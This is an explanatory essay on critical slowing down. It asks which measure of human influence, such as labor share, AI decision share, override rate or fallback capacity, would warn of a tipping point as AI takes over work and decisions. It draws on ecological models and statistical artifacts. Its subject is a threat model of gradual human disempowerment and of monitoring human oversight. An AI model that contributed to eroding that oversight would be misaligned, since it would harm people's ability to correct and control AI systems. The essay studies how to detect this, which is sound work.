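# Which measure of human influence would slow down before a tipping point

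## What is critical slowing down, and what would it mean for human influence?

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little as AI takes over work and decisions, without any AI system ever seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that social systems serve human wants fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep those citizens productive, and human police officers can refuse an order. Once machines do the earning and the policing, the government depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one domain to spread to the others, and they think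 the result could be effectively irreversible.

For the economy, they also propose measuring the labor share of GDP (which in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century), the AI share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from people rather than AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. The political measures are vaguer: the complexity of legislation (a rough sign of whether people can still follow it), the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

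Nearly everything on that list measures the level of influence people have now, not whether they would regain it after losing a little. Suppose a hypothetical tax office lets an AI system handle every appeal for a month while the staff clear a backlog. If the office is robust, the staff take the appeals back within three weeks. The next time something similar happens, it takes them two months, and the time after that, half a year. The fraction of appeals that AI handles in an ordinary month might hardly have changed over the whole period, even though the staff now take much longer to recover their role.

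Physicists and ecologists call this lengthening of recovery critical slowing down. It occurs as a system nears certain kinds of tipping point. A tipping point is a value of some slowly changing condition at which a small further change moves the system to a different state that is hard to leave. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie for human influence as one of their open research questions. The question was still open in 2026, when *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* repeated it for military AI and called for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment.

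No one has shown that human influence has a tipping point. It may decline smoothly and come back just as smoothly when people want it back. The question here is which measurement would reveal a tipping point beforehand if one existed.

### Why recovery slows

In a fishery, for example, fishing removes fish and breeding replaces them. Up to a certain intensity of fishing, the stock settles at a somewhat lower level. Past that intensity it collapses, and reducing fishing to slightly below the old limit does not bring it back. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that recovery usually requires reversing the condition that caused the collapse well beyond the point where the collapse began, an effect called hysteresis.

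Such collapses are hard to predict because the stock may look much the same until shortly before they happen. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), a review in *Nature*, collected the evidence that the system's recovery from small disturbances slows down earlier. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on tipping in the climate and in societies, illustrates this with a ball in a well. In a steep well, a nudged ball rolls back at once. As the tipping point approaches, the well gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return after the same nudge.

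The standard mathematical form of this is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write its simplest version, the normal form, as

dX = −(X² + λ)dt + σdW

Here X is the state of the system, λ is the slowly changing condition, dW is a stream of small random shocks and σ is their strength. Without the shocks, when λ is negative, X changes at the rate |λ| − X², which is zero at √|λ| and −√|λ|. The rate is negative just above √|λ| and positive just below it, so X returns from either side, which makes √|λ| the stable state. Around −√|λ| the signs are reversed, so any small deviation grows. This value is the edge, and a system that falls below it does not come back. As λ rises to zero, the stable state and the edge move towards each other, meet and disappear. When λ is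 above zero, X falls until, in a real system, something outside the equation stops it.

To get the recovery rate, let y be a small deviation from the stable state, so that X = √|λ| + y. The rate of change becomes |λ| − (√|λ| + y)², which multiplies out to −2√|λ|·y − y². For small y the last term hardly counts, and what remains is dy/dt = −αy with

α = 2√|λ|

A deviation therefore shrinks as e^(−αt), and about 37 percent of it is left after the recovery time, 1/α. When λ reaches zero, so does α.

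When shocks are included, they add σ² to the variance of y per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times the variance. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2α). Over an interval Δ, the old deviation shrinks by the factor e^(−αΔ) and the new shocks are independent of it, so the correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−αΔ). Slower recovery, meaning a smaller α, therefore produces larger swings and makes each value more like the last.

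The numbers below are an illustration with assumed values: shocks of strength σ = 0.1, time in months and one measurement a month.

| λ | Stable state | Recovery rate α | Recovery time | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 months | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 month | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 months | 0.0125 | 0.67 |

At λ = −0.25 the condition has covered three quarters of the distance to the tipping point, but the recovery time has only doubled. Because of the square root, most of the lengthening comes late, and it may come too late to give warning. At λ = −0.01 the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, while the stable state and the edge are only 0.2 apart, so an ordinary run of shocks would carry the system over the edge. The formula is also no longer accurate at that point, because it assumes small deviations.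 Scheffer and colleagues likewise note that in real systems disturbances will often trigger the transition well before the bifurcation.

Recovery is worth measuring even though the state itself falls from 1 to 0.2 in the table, because nobody knows in advance at what level a real system tips. A labor share of 40 percent might be safe in one economy, while 55 percent might be close to tipping in another. The recovery rate, however, falls to zero at the tipping point in every system with a fold. This known end point is less useful in practice because measurement errors lower the autocorrelation, and Scheffer and colleagues advise judging the signals by their trend rather than their absolute values.

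### How researchers score a warning

The direct way to measure the recovery rate is to disturb the system slightly and time its return. This is impractical for most systems outside a laboratory, so researchers rely on shocks that happen anyway. They take a series of measurements, remove its slow trend, and compute the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of what is left within a sliding window. They can then calculate the recovery rate from the autocorrelation φ with α = −log(φ)/Δ, where Δ is the time between measurements. In monthly data, a φ of 0.67 gives the recovery rate of 0.4 shown in the table. In the model of a harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues use, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 under light harvesting to 0.091 near the tipping point, and the autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

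Kendall's τ is the usual measure of whether an indicator is rising. Each pair of windows counts as +1 if the later one has the higher value and −1 if it has the lower, and τ is the sum divided by the number of pairs. A series that rises at every step scores 1, one that falls at every step scores −1, and one without a trend should score near zero. Five windows with autocorrelations of 0.37, 0.45, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61 form ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

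That result may be due to chance, even though it looks strong. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated a harvested population 400 times with the harvest held constant, so it was not approaching a tipping point, and still obtained a wide range of positive and negative τ values. Neighboring windows share most of their data, which makes chance drifts look like trends, especially when the windows are large. With windows covering 5 percent of the series, one value of τ was higher than 90 percent of those from the trendless runs, but with windows covering half the series, the same value was higher than only 60 percent. Chen and colleagues recommend a modified Mann–Kendall trend test, which accounts for the overlap when assessing significance.

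They also let the harvest rate rise and then thinned out the data. With 2,000 observations or more, τ tended to be positive, as it should. With 200 or fewer, its distribution was almost symmetric about zero, much as it would be for random noise. The harvest rate rose only from 0.6 to 1.1, and the tipping point was at 2.60, so the experiment covered the early part of the approach, where slowing is faint. A shorter series might be enough closer to the tipping point. But 200 quarterly figures cover fifty years, and no statistic on the use of today's AI systems goes back nearly that far.

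A rising τ also gives no date for the tipping point. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that no one can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time scale. They want warnings to take the form "a tipping point within so many years", which we can later check against what happened.

### What the method takes for granted

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's central assumption is τ_y ≪ τ_x ≪ τ_λ, where τ_y is how long the shocks last, τ_x is how long the system takes to recover, and τ_λ is how long the condition λ takes to change (none of these is Kendall's τ). Because the shocks are much shorter than the recovery, they can be treated as random noise. Because λ changes much more slowly than the system recovers, the system has time to settle, and the variance in a window describes a single state. The window must therefore be many recovery times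 long but short enough for λ to stay nearly fixed within it. Near the tipping point, where the signal is strongest, recovery slows until τ_x is no longer small compared with τ_λ, and the assumption fails.

Du Plessis and colleagues add further conditions. The system must tip by passing slowly through a bifurcation, the noise must be simple and weak, the data must be plentiful, and the trend in the driving condition must be consistent. Systems can also tip without a bifurcation. In noise-induced tipping, a large shock throws the system out of a state that was still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the driving condition changes so fast that the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium and ends up in a different state, even though no stable state vanished. Recovery does not have to slow before either kind of tipping. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in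 complex ecological systems*, describe tipping by bifurcation as one of many mathematical structures that produce the same abrupt change.

False alarms also occur. Scheffer and colleagues point out that recovery also slows, though less markedly, before thresholds where a system changes quickly but reversibly. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, in which certain systems amplify each shock for a while before it dies out. Their variance and autocorrelation can rise while they are still far from any bifurcation. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that the classical signs are necessary for an approaching transition but not sufficient. Even "necessary" looks too strong, since their review describes models in which recovery speeds up before the transition, because the range of states from which the system can return narrows while the pull back stays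 strong.

### From fish to human influence

In the fishery, the amount of fish is a state variable because it takes part in the feedbacks that keep the system stable or tip it. Fewer fish, for example, produce fewer young. The intensity of fishing is the driver, the condition that changes slowly and pushes the system towards the tipping point. The harbor master measures neither of these directly, but weighs the fish that the boats land each week. That weight is an observable, which means anything someone measures. Landings depend on the stock, but also on the weather and on how many boats went out, and they can stay high for some time while the stock shrinks if the crews stay out longer. An order parameter is a single quantity whose value shows which collective state a whole system is in. For a coast with forty connected bays, it might be the fraction of bays with a healthy stock.

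Human influence is much harder to sort under these headings because there is no accepted model of it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models one part of the problem, the loss of skill. Its state variables are human capability H and delegation D, and its driver is AI capability K. In the model, people gain skill by doing tasks and lose it by delegating them, and they delegate more as K rises relative to H. In the simulations, average H stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80 but fell to 0.16 at K = 0.90, with the steepest drop near K = 0.85.

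This is a property of the equations, and there is little evidence that they describe the real world. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to a single measured decline in each of four fields, which, as they acknowledge, leaves no data to test the fit. Their larger test, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI. The kind of tipping also matters. In the noise-free version of the model, a small increase in delegation dies away at the rate γ(1 − K), where γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between K and H, so recovery stops only at K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations, much like noise-induced tipping. At K = 0.85, recovery would be noticeably slower, at 30% of its speed at K = 0.5, but still far from stopping.

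Their estimates of K put the ratio of AI scores to expert human scores, averaged over four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, at 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in March 2023 and 0.96 for its GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Test scores are a rough measure of capability at work. But if the real driver changes at a similar pace, an institution that needs a year or two to recover from a shock does not meet the condition that it recover much faster than the driver changes. Rate-induced tipping then becomes a real possibility.

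Four quantities are the main candidates for a measure that would slow down in time:

- The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work.
- The decision share is the fraction of decisions or tasks of a given kind that AI makes or carries out.
- The override rate is the fraction of AI outputs or actions that a person rejects, changes or stops.
- Fallback capacity is how well people and institutions could do the work if someone withdrew the AI.

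The model of Park and colleagues includes delegation and human capability as state variables, and these are closely related to the decision share and fallback capacity. It does not include the labor share or the override rate, which may reflect the state of the system only indirectly, as the weight of fish landed reflects the stock in the sea. This difference matters because *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) warns that in a system with many variables, a quantity chosen beforehand may show no slowing, or even the opposite.

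## Why can a tipping point show in one measurement and not in another?

A system with several state variables is like a ball in a bowl. As the tipping point approaches, the bowl flattens in one direction and becomes a trough. A ball pushed along the trough returns slowly, while a ball pushed up the side returns about as quickly as before. The trough represents the critical direction, the combination of state variables along which recovery slows. A measurement can show this slowdown only to the extent that it picks up movement in that direction. The same system can therefore look stable in one measurement and close to tipping in another, as *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) points out.

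### How stable fluctuations hide the signal

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work through the simplest case. X is the position along the critical direction, and it follows the normal form of the fold. Y is some other quantity that fluctuates around zero, with shocks of strength τ and a recovery rate β that has nothing to do with the tipping point. In the hypothetical tax office, X might be how firmly the staff hold on to their role, and Y the ordinary swings in how many taxpayers appeal. The observer sees only a mixture of the two:

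Z = cos θ·X + sin θ·Y

Here θ is the angle between the measurement and the critical direction. At 0° the observer sees X alone, and at 90° only Y.

X and Y fluctuate independently, so their contributions to the variance add up. The one-variable formula gives X a variance of σ²/(4√|λ|), and Y has a constant variance of τ²/(2β). With σ_X² = cos²θ·σ² and σ_Y² = sin²θ·τ² for the parts of the shocks that reach the measurement, the result is

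Var(Z) = σ_X²/(4√|λ|) + σ_Y²/(2β)

As λ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit while the second stays constant. The variance of Z therefore eventually rises steeply unless θ is exactly 90°, but this can happen very late. The table illustrates this with assumed values of 1 for σ_X² and 5 for the stable part.

| λ | Part from X | Stable part | Observed variance | Rise since λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
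| −1 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 | – |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5% |
| −0.04 | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 | 19% |
| −0.01 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 43% |

(Shocks this strong would throw a real system over the edge long before λ = −0.01. Multiplying both parts by the same small number avoids this and leaves the percentages unchanged.)

The variance along the critical direction rises tenfold, but the observer sees a rise of only 43 percent. Suppose the observer mistakes Z for X and uses its variance to estimate the distance to the tipping point. In the one-variable formula, |λ| is proportional to 1/variance², so (5.25/7.5)², or 49 percent, of the distance seems to remain, when only 1 percent does. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prove that in their model this mistake always leads the observer to overestimate the remaining distance. The constant part of the observed variance makes every proportional rise smaller.

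They also set an alarm threshold at 50 percent above the starting variance. With the numbers in the table, X alone would cross that threshold 56 percent of the way to the tipping point, while Z would cross it 99 percent of the way.

Autocorrelation has a similar problem. The autocorrelation of Z is an average of those of X and Y, weighted by how much each contributes to the variance, so it also depends on how fast Y, the stable part, fluctuates. With monthly measurements and the same variances as before, the lag-1 autocorrelation of X rises from 0.14 to 0.82 as λ goes from −1 to −0.01. If Y recovers in half a month, the autocorrelation of Z rises only from 0.14 to 0.36, which suggests a recovery time of one month when the true figure is five. If Y takes ten months to recover, the autocorrelation of Z rises from 0.87 to 0.88, a change too small to notice. The second case seems more worrying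 for economic data because business cycles last for years.

The result holds even if Y combines several processes or doesn't have a bell-shaped distribution, but it requires the statistics of Y to stay the same as λ changes. That is a strong assumption for an economy being rebuilt around AI. If the unrelated fluctuations grow or shrink over the same years, the observed variance may rise without any slowing or fall despite slowing. Even when the assumption holds, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence that a system is far from tipping.

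### Levels and rates of change

In a second model, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the system momentum, like a heavy ball rolling through syrup. Shocks now change the velocity V, and the velocity changes the position X. With η for the friction and α for the strength of the pull back towards the stable state, the variances are

Var(X) = σ²/(2ηα) and Var(V) = σ²/(2η)

As α falls to zero at the tipping point, the variance of the position grows without limit, but the variance of the velocity stays the same. The autocorrelation of the velocity shows no slowing either. The ball's speed depends on the balance between the shocks and the friction, and neither changes as the well gets shallower. The ball therefore rolls about as fast as before but goes further before it turns back.

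This suggests measuring levels rather than rates of change. The model alone is weak support for this because it comes from mechanics, and no one has shown that human influence has anything like momentum. But the one-variable model without momentum supports the same choice. In that model, the variance of the change from one month to the next is 2(1 − φ) times the variance of the level, where φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. With σ = 1, moving λ from −1 to −0.01 raises the variance of the level from 0.25 to 2.5, but raises the variance of the monthly change only from 0.43 to 0.91. The warning consists of slow fluctuations in the level, so converting a monthly series to growth figures before looking for slowing removes much of the evidence.

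Levels usually have a trend, which looks like slow wandering if left in the data, but removing it can also shrink the rise in variance before a tipping point. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated the noisy fold 10,000 times while the driver moved steadily through the tipping point. Variance across all the runs at each moment rose steeply. Anyone watching a real system has only one run and must use a sliding window, which gave a much smaller rise even when Lohmann subtracted the exact trend. The rise was smaller still when he instead subtracted a straight line fitted in each window, as one would have to with real data. It therefore makes sense to keep the level and remove as little from it as possible.

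"Rate" has two meanings here. The override rate is the fraction of outputs overridden at a given time, so it is a level. Its month-to-month change is a rate of change.

### A collapse that only the juveniles reveal

In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's mixture the signal is late. It can also be missing altogether from the variable that is about to collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, studied a model of juvenile prey J, adult prey A and predators P that eat only adults:

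dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − μP

Adults produce juveniles, and juveniles grow up at the rate J/(1 + J²). This rate peaks at J = 1 and then falls, because crowded juveniles grow more slowly. The driver is the predators' death rate μ.

The number of predators is steady only when the density of adult prey, A, equals the predators' death rate, μ. A higher death rate among predators therefore means more adult prey, more births and more crowding among the young. As juveniles become more numerous, the rate at which they mature or die rises to a peak of 0.553, then falls because crowding slows their growth, and passes 0.553 again only at much higher densities. This creates a fold at μ = 0.553, beyond which the birth rate exceeds the peak, juveniles accumulate, hardly any of them mature, and the predators starve for lack of adults to eat.

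Boerlijst and colleagues raised μ from 0.4 in steps of 0.001 and ran the model for 60,000 time units at each step, with small random shocks to the death rates. They looked for a rise in autocorrelation and in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Shocks hit | Juveniles | Adults | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | warning | silent | silent |
| Adults only | silent | silent | silent |
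| All three, independently | warning | silent | silent |
| All three, in step | silent | silent | silent |

The predators are the group that collapses, but they never show a warning. When the shocks hit only adults, or all three groups in step, the autocorrelation of every group fell as the collapse approached. Lack of data cannot explain this, since Boerlijst and colleagues used 50,000 time units at every step, far more than any real monitoring program will have.

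A tipping point can show in one measurement and not in another because recovery may slow in a direction that only one of them picks up. These directions are eigenvectors. A small deviation along an eigenvector shrinks without turning into another kind of deviation, and each eigenvector has its own recovery rate. At a fold, one of these rates reaches zero, and its eigenvector is the critical direction. In this model, the critical direction lies almost entirely along the juvenile axis. At the tipping point, the equations give a deviation of −0.09 in the predators and none in the adults for a deviation of 1 in the juveniles. Recovery therefore slows as the theory requires, but the slowing shows mainly in the juveniles.

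The source of the shocks also matters, for a less obvious reason. If a lucky season leaves extra adults, they produce extra young but also feed extra predators, which then push the number of adults below normal for a while. The missing births cancel the earlier surplus, and the juveniles end up about where they started. Shocks to the adults therefore hardly push the system along the trough. A shock that raises all three death rates together kills juveniles but also predators, so more adults survive to breed. Near the tipping point, these two effects almost cancel as well. The remaining fluctuations are in the other two directions, in which the system becomes more stable as it approaches the collapse.

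There was still no warning when Boerlijst and colleagues made the shocks to the adults last longer or applied them directly to population numbers. The warning was also absent at the model's other fold and, for juvenile and adult consumers, in a much more detailed model that tracks each consumer's body size. All of these examples came from published work, so such cases are probably not extremely rare, but they leave open how common they are. They worry that fisheries often count only mature fish. Someone monitoring human influence could make the same mistake by watching the quantity whose loss would matter most, as a conservationist might watch the predators.

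### Which variable to watch

*How to avoid silent catastrophes by improving early warning signal detection* (Patterson, Strang and Abbott, 2019) turns examples like this into a general rule. The strength of the signal is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the critical direction and the observed one. A measurement 30° from the critical direction keeps 75 percent of the signal, one at 60° keeps 25 percent, and one at 80° keeps 3 percent. The signal is also stronger when the main shocks push the system along the critical direction.

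Their later paper, *When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals* (2021), applies this to choosing which of two species to watch. If the two compete or help each other, the better choice is generally the species that limits its own growth less. Suppose two competitors harm each other equally, but one limits itself only a quarter as strongly as the other. At the tipping point, the swings of the less self-limited species along the critical direction are twice as large, so their variance is four times as large. If one species eats the other, the better choice is the one with the smaller effect on its partner. These rules appear to hold in at least some larger communities, though Patterson and colleagues found that strong signals become harder to detect as the number of species grows.

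Applying such rules requires knowing who affects whom and how strongly. Ecologists sometimes know this, but nobody has measured these effects for people, institutions and AI systems. Simpler rules of thumb also conflict. *Identifying best-indicator species for abrupt transitions in multispecies communities* found the strongest trends in the species that were collapsing or invading, the opposite of what happened to the predators that Boerlijst and colleagues studied. Measures of the whole community were better indicators on average than single species, and the number of links a species had to others did not predict how good an indicator it was.

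*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments with yeast, cyanobacteria and an entire lake to which researchers added a predator. In each experiment, the signals appeared before the transition, but the experimenters already had good reasons to expect a fold and knew roughly where it would come from. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) is much less encouraging about lakes. Boettiger and colleagues also wrote that little was known about how to choose the right variable.

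### When the fluctuations shrink

Variance can also fall before a transition. Boettiger and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Schreiber in which a fast-breeding prey fluctuates chaotically and dies out once predation passes a threshold. As predation approaches that threshold, the variance falls while the autocorrelation rises, so the two standard indicators give opposite signals. In a food-chain model by Hastings and Wysham, a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, and neither the variance nor the skewness (the lopsidedness of the fluctuations) changes beforehand. The reasoning behind critical slowing down does not apply to either system, because neither is resting in a state that gradually becomes less stable.

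*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) explains how fluctuations can shrink without any chaos. Squeezing a well to half its width without changing its depth makes the sides steeper, so the ball recovers four times as fast and the variance drops to a quarter. The swings are half as wide, but the edge is also half as far away, so a typical swing comes as close to escaping as before. Everything happens four times as fast, including the escape. Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory in this way. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and every population had collapsed by time 871.

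A tax office might behave like this if it cut its staff to the minimum and enforced strict daily targets. It would clear small backlogs within a day and its figures would look steadier, but one bad month could leave it unable to take the appeals back from the AI. An office that had become more robust could produce the same figures. Titus and colleagues concede that a well that gets deeper as it narrows produces the same statistics while the risk falls. Slowing down and speeding up can also happen at the same time and hide each other. Steady data are therefore reassuring only if we have some idea of the mechanism behind them.

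### Five conditions for a usable observable

These results lead to five conditions that a measure of human influence should meet before anyone relies on it for a warning.

1. It takes part in the feedback that keeps the system stable or tips it. Strictly speaking, a side effect could carry the signal too, if it followed the critical direction closely, but then it would be hard to know what a rise meant. Lohmann's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Its total flow is the standard summary of its state and clearly separates the present state from a collapsed one, but in several models the flow gives no warning before the collapse. Picking whichever variable shows the largest rise is no solution, because studies that searched a simulated collapse for rising variability found about as many regions and variables where it fell.

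2. It loads strongly on the critical direction compared with unrelated noise. If the stable part in the first table were 0.05 instead of 5, the observed variance would rise from 0.30 to 2.55, more than eightfold. Lohmann and Gottwald add that the measure should keep moving the same way all the way from the stable state to the edge. If it rises at first and then falls back, a large excursion towards the edge can look like a small one.

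3. It is available often within one recovery time and over many recovery times. Suppose an office needs three months to recover from a shock. In yearly figures, a doubling of that time raises the autocorrelation only from 0.02 to 0.14, and thirty years of data leave an error of about 0.18. In monthly figures the rise is from 0.72 to 0.85, with an error of about 0.04 over the same thirty years. Daily figures for a single year would not be enough, because they cover only four recovery times.

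4. The shocks that disturb it are visible or steady. Variance doubles when the recovery rate halves, but also when σ² doubles, and the variance alone cannot tell these apart. Autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, but it does depend on how long each one lasts. According to *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, correlated shocks whose statistics change over time can produce a false appearance of slowing. If a shock is visible, such as an AI outage with a known date, one can simply time the recovery. It still has to push the system along the critical direction, as the shocks to the adult prey did not.

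5. Its measurement error does not change with its level. If the errors are independent of the state, their variance adds to that of the fluctuations. Suppose the true variance doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 while the error variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the quantity has moved into a range where it is easier to measure. The total is 0.75 both times, and the warning is gone. If the error grows with the level instead, a perfectly stable system will seem to be heading for a tipping point.

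## How can a percentage give a false warning?

Most proposed measures of human influence are percentages, including the decision share, the override rate and the labor share. Fallback capacity would often be a percentage too, such as the share of cases staff can finish during an outage. A percentage based on a limited number of cases always violates the fifth condition, because its measurement error depends on its level.

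Suppose the hypothetical tax office decides n appeals a month, and each appeal independently has a probability p of going to the AI. Score an appeal 1 if the AI decides it and 0 if a person does, so that the average score is p. A score of 1 is 1 − p above the average and has probability p, and a score of 0 is p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance of one score is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

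The monthly share is the average of n independent scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n.

With 400 appeals a month, this sampling variance is 0.000049 when the AI decides 2 percent of them and 0.000625 when it decides half. This 12.8-fold rise has nothing to do with resilience, because the calculation includes no feedback or recovery. If the share climbs steadily from 2 to 50 percent, the expected variance rises at every step, so Kendall's τ is 1, its maximum. The variance would cross the alarm threshold that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, 50 percent above its starting value, when the share reached only 3 percent. Between 50 and 98 percent, the variance falls by the same factor of 12.8, so the office would seem to become steadier as the AI took over almost all the appeals.

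Counting every appeal does not solve this. Even if the office records all 400, the kinds of appeal that arrive in a given month depend partly on luck, so the share still varies by chance. The same problem affects the percentages that AI companies publish on how much code or research AI produces, and override rates, which are close to zero where people seldom override. The labor share is affected least, because it is a ratio of sums of money rather than a count of cases and, at least in the United States, has barely changed.

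### Changing the scale

Statisticians often convert percentages to another scale before analyzing them. If g is the conversion function and g′ is its slope, a small error e in a share p becomes an error of about g′(p)·e, so the variance is multiplied by about g′(p)².

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which makes the sampling variance about 1/(np(1 − p)). This turns the artifact upside down: the variance is now smallest at 50 percent and grows towards both ends. The arcsine square root, arcsin(√p), has the slope 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). When this is squared and multiplied by p(1 − p)/n, the p's cancel and the sampling variance is about 1/(4n) at every level. For 400 cases a month:

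| Share | Sampling variance of the share | On the logit scale | On the arcsine scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.000049 | 0.128 | 0.000625 |
| 10% | 0.000225 | 0.028 | 0.000625 |
| 50% | 0.000625 | 0.010 | 0.000625 |
| 90% | 0.000225 | 0.028 | 0.000625 |
| 98% | 0.000049 | 0.128 | 0.000625 |

(Both approximations get worse when only one or two of the 400 cases fall on the rarer side, and the logit is infinite in a month with none.)

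An analyst who used logits to avoid a false alarm between 2 and 50 percent would therefore get one between 50 and 98 percent. The arcsine scale avoids both, but it also changes the real fluctuations, because its slope multiplies them too. If the true share fluctuates around its trend by 1.4 percentage points at every level, the variance of these fluctuations stays the same between 50 and 90 percent on the original scale, but grows 2.8-fold on the arcsine scale and 7.7-fold on the logit scale.

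Which scale is right depends on how shocks affect the office. If a faulty software update sends twenty appeals back to the staff whatever the AI's share is, the percentage scale is right. But if the update reduces the odds of AI handling by a tenth, the real fluctuations are constant in logits and shrink in percentage points near 0 and 100 percent. Raising the AI's share from 50 to 90 percent then cuts the real variance in percentage points to 13 percent of what it was. Even if the office also took twice as long to recover, which doubles the variance, the variance in percentage points would still fall by 74 percent.

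### Why autocorrelation is affected too

Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations, so it might seem to escape the problem. It doesn't, because sampling luck in one month has no connection with luck in the next. Let V_s be the variance of the real fluctuations, V_m the sampling variance and ρ the true lag-1 autocorrelation. The covariance between neighboring months comes only from the real part and equals ρ·V_s, while the total variance is V_s + V_m. The observed autocorrelation is therefore

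ρ·V_s/(V_s + V_m)

For example, with ρ = 0.8, V_s = 0.0002 and 400 appeals a month, the observed autocorrelation is 0.19 at a share of 50 percent and 0.38 at 90 percent. It doubles even though the office recovers as fast as before. Converting these values to recovery times gives an apparent increase from 0.6 to 1.0 months, but the true recovery time is 4.5 months throughout.

The same effect can hide real slowing. Suppose the share rises from 10 to 50 percent while ρ increases from 0.8 to 0.9, so the recovery time more than doubles. With shocks of constant strength, V_s grows to 0.00038, but V_m grows too, and the observed autocorrelation falls from 0.38 to 0.34.

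Changing the scale does not help here because the slope multiplies both V_s and V_m, so it cancels out of the formula. This holds at least for small fluctuations around a level that hardly changes within the window.

In the example with constant V_s, the total variance halves between 50 and 90 percent while the autocorrelation doubles. More sampling noise always raises the variance and lowers the autocorrelation, so an analyst who required both to rise would avoid a false warning. This protection fails if the real fluctuations shrink near the ends of the scale, as they do when shocks act on the odds. If V_s is 0.0002 at a share of 50 percent, it is then only 0.000026 at 10 percent. As the share rises from 10 to 50 percent, the total variance grows 3.3-fold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.08 to 0.19. Both standard indicators therefore give a warning, although the recovery has not changed.

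*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (Cui, Olthof and colleagues, 2025) argues that slowing overshadows every other influence on variance and autocorrelation once a system is close enough to its tipping point. This is true in theory, but the system may have to be very close. In the example at 50 percent, V_s has to grow 3.1-fold just to equal the sampling variance. In the fold, the variance is proportional to 1/√|λ|, so the system has covered 90 percent of the distance to the tipping point by the time the two are equal.

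### What psychologists found with rating scales

Psychologists ran into this problem because they ask people to rate their feelings on scales with fixed ends. Someone whose average happiness is 100 out of 100 must have answered 100 every time, so a high average leaves little room for variation. *Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the standard deviation by the largest one possible at the observed average. For a share based on n cases, the result is about 1/√n whatever the average share, which removes the artifact. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* (2025), an ecology paper, uses nearly the same correction. It divides the variance by the product of the average's distances from the two ends of the scale, which for a share gives σ²/(p(1 − p)).

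The artifact is large in real data. Mestdagh and colleagues analyzed 17 million attractiveness ratings by 135,359 users of a dating site. The correlation between a user's standard deviation and the largest one possible at that user's average rating was 0.57 before the correction and −0.01 after it.

Emotional instability is one of the criteria for diagnosing borderline personality disorder. In a study of 34 patients and 30 healthy people, the patients' negative emotions varied much more, but were also higher on average. Once Mestdagh and colleagues corrected for the higher average, the difference in variability was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.73 for feeling depressed and 0.19 for negative emotions overall). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the researchers ask for replication before anyone revises the diagnosis.

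A correction can restore an effect as well as remove it. Among 95 people who rated their self-esteem ten times a day for a week, those with more variable self-esteem had more symptoms of depression. The link disappeared when Mestdagh and colleagues controlled for average self-esteem in the usual linear way (p = 0.16), but returned when they used the relative standard deviation instead (p = 0.014). Because the result depends so much on the choice of correction, it is weak evidence for or against a link.

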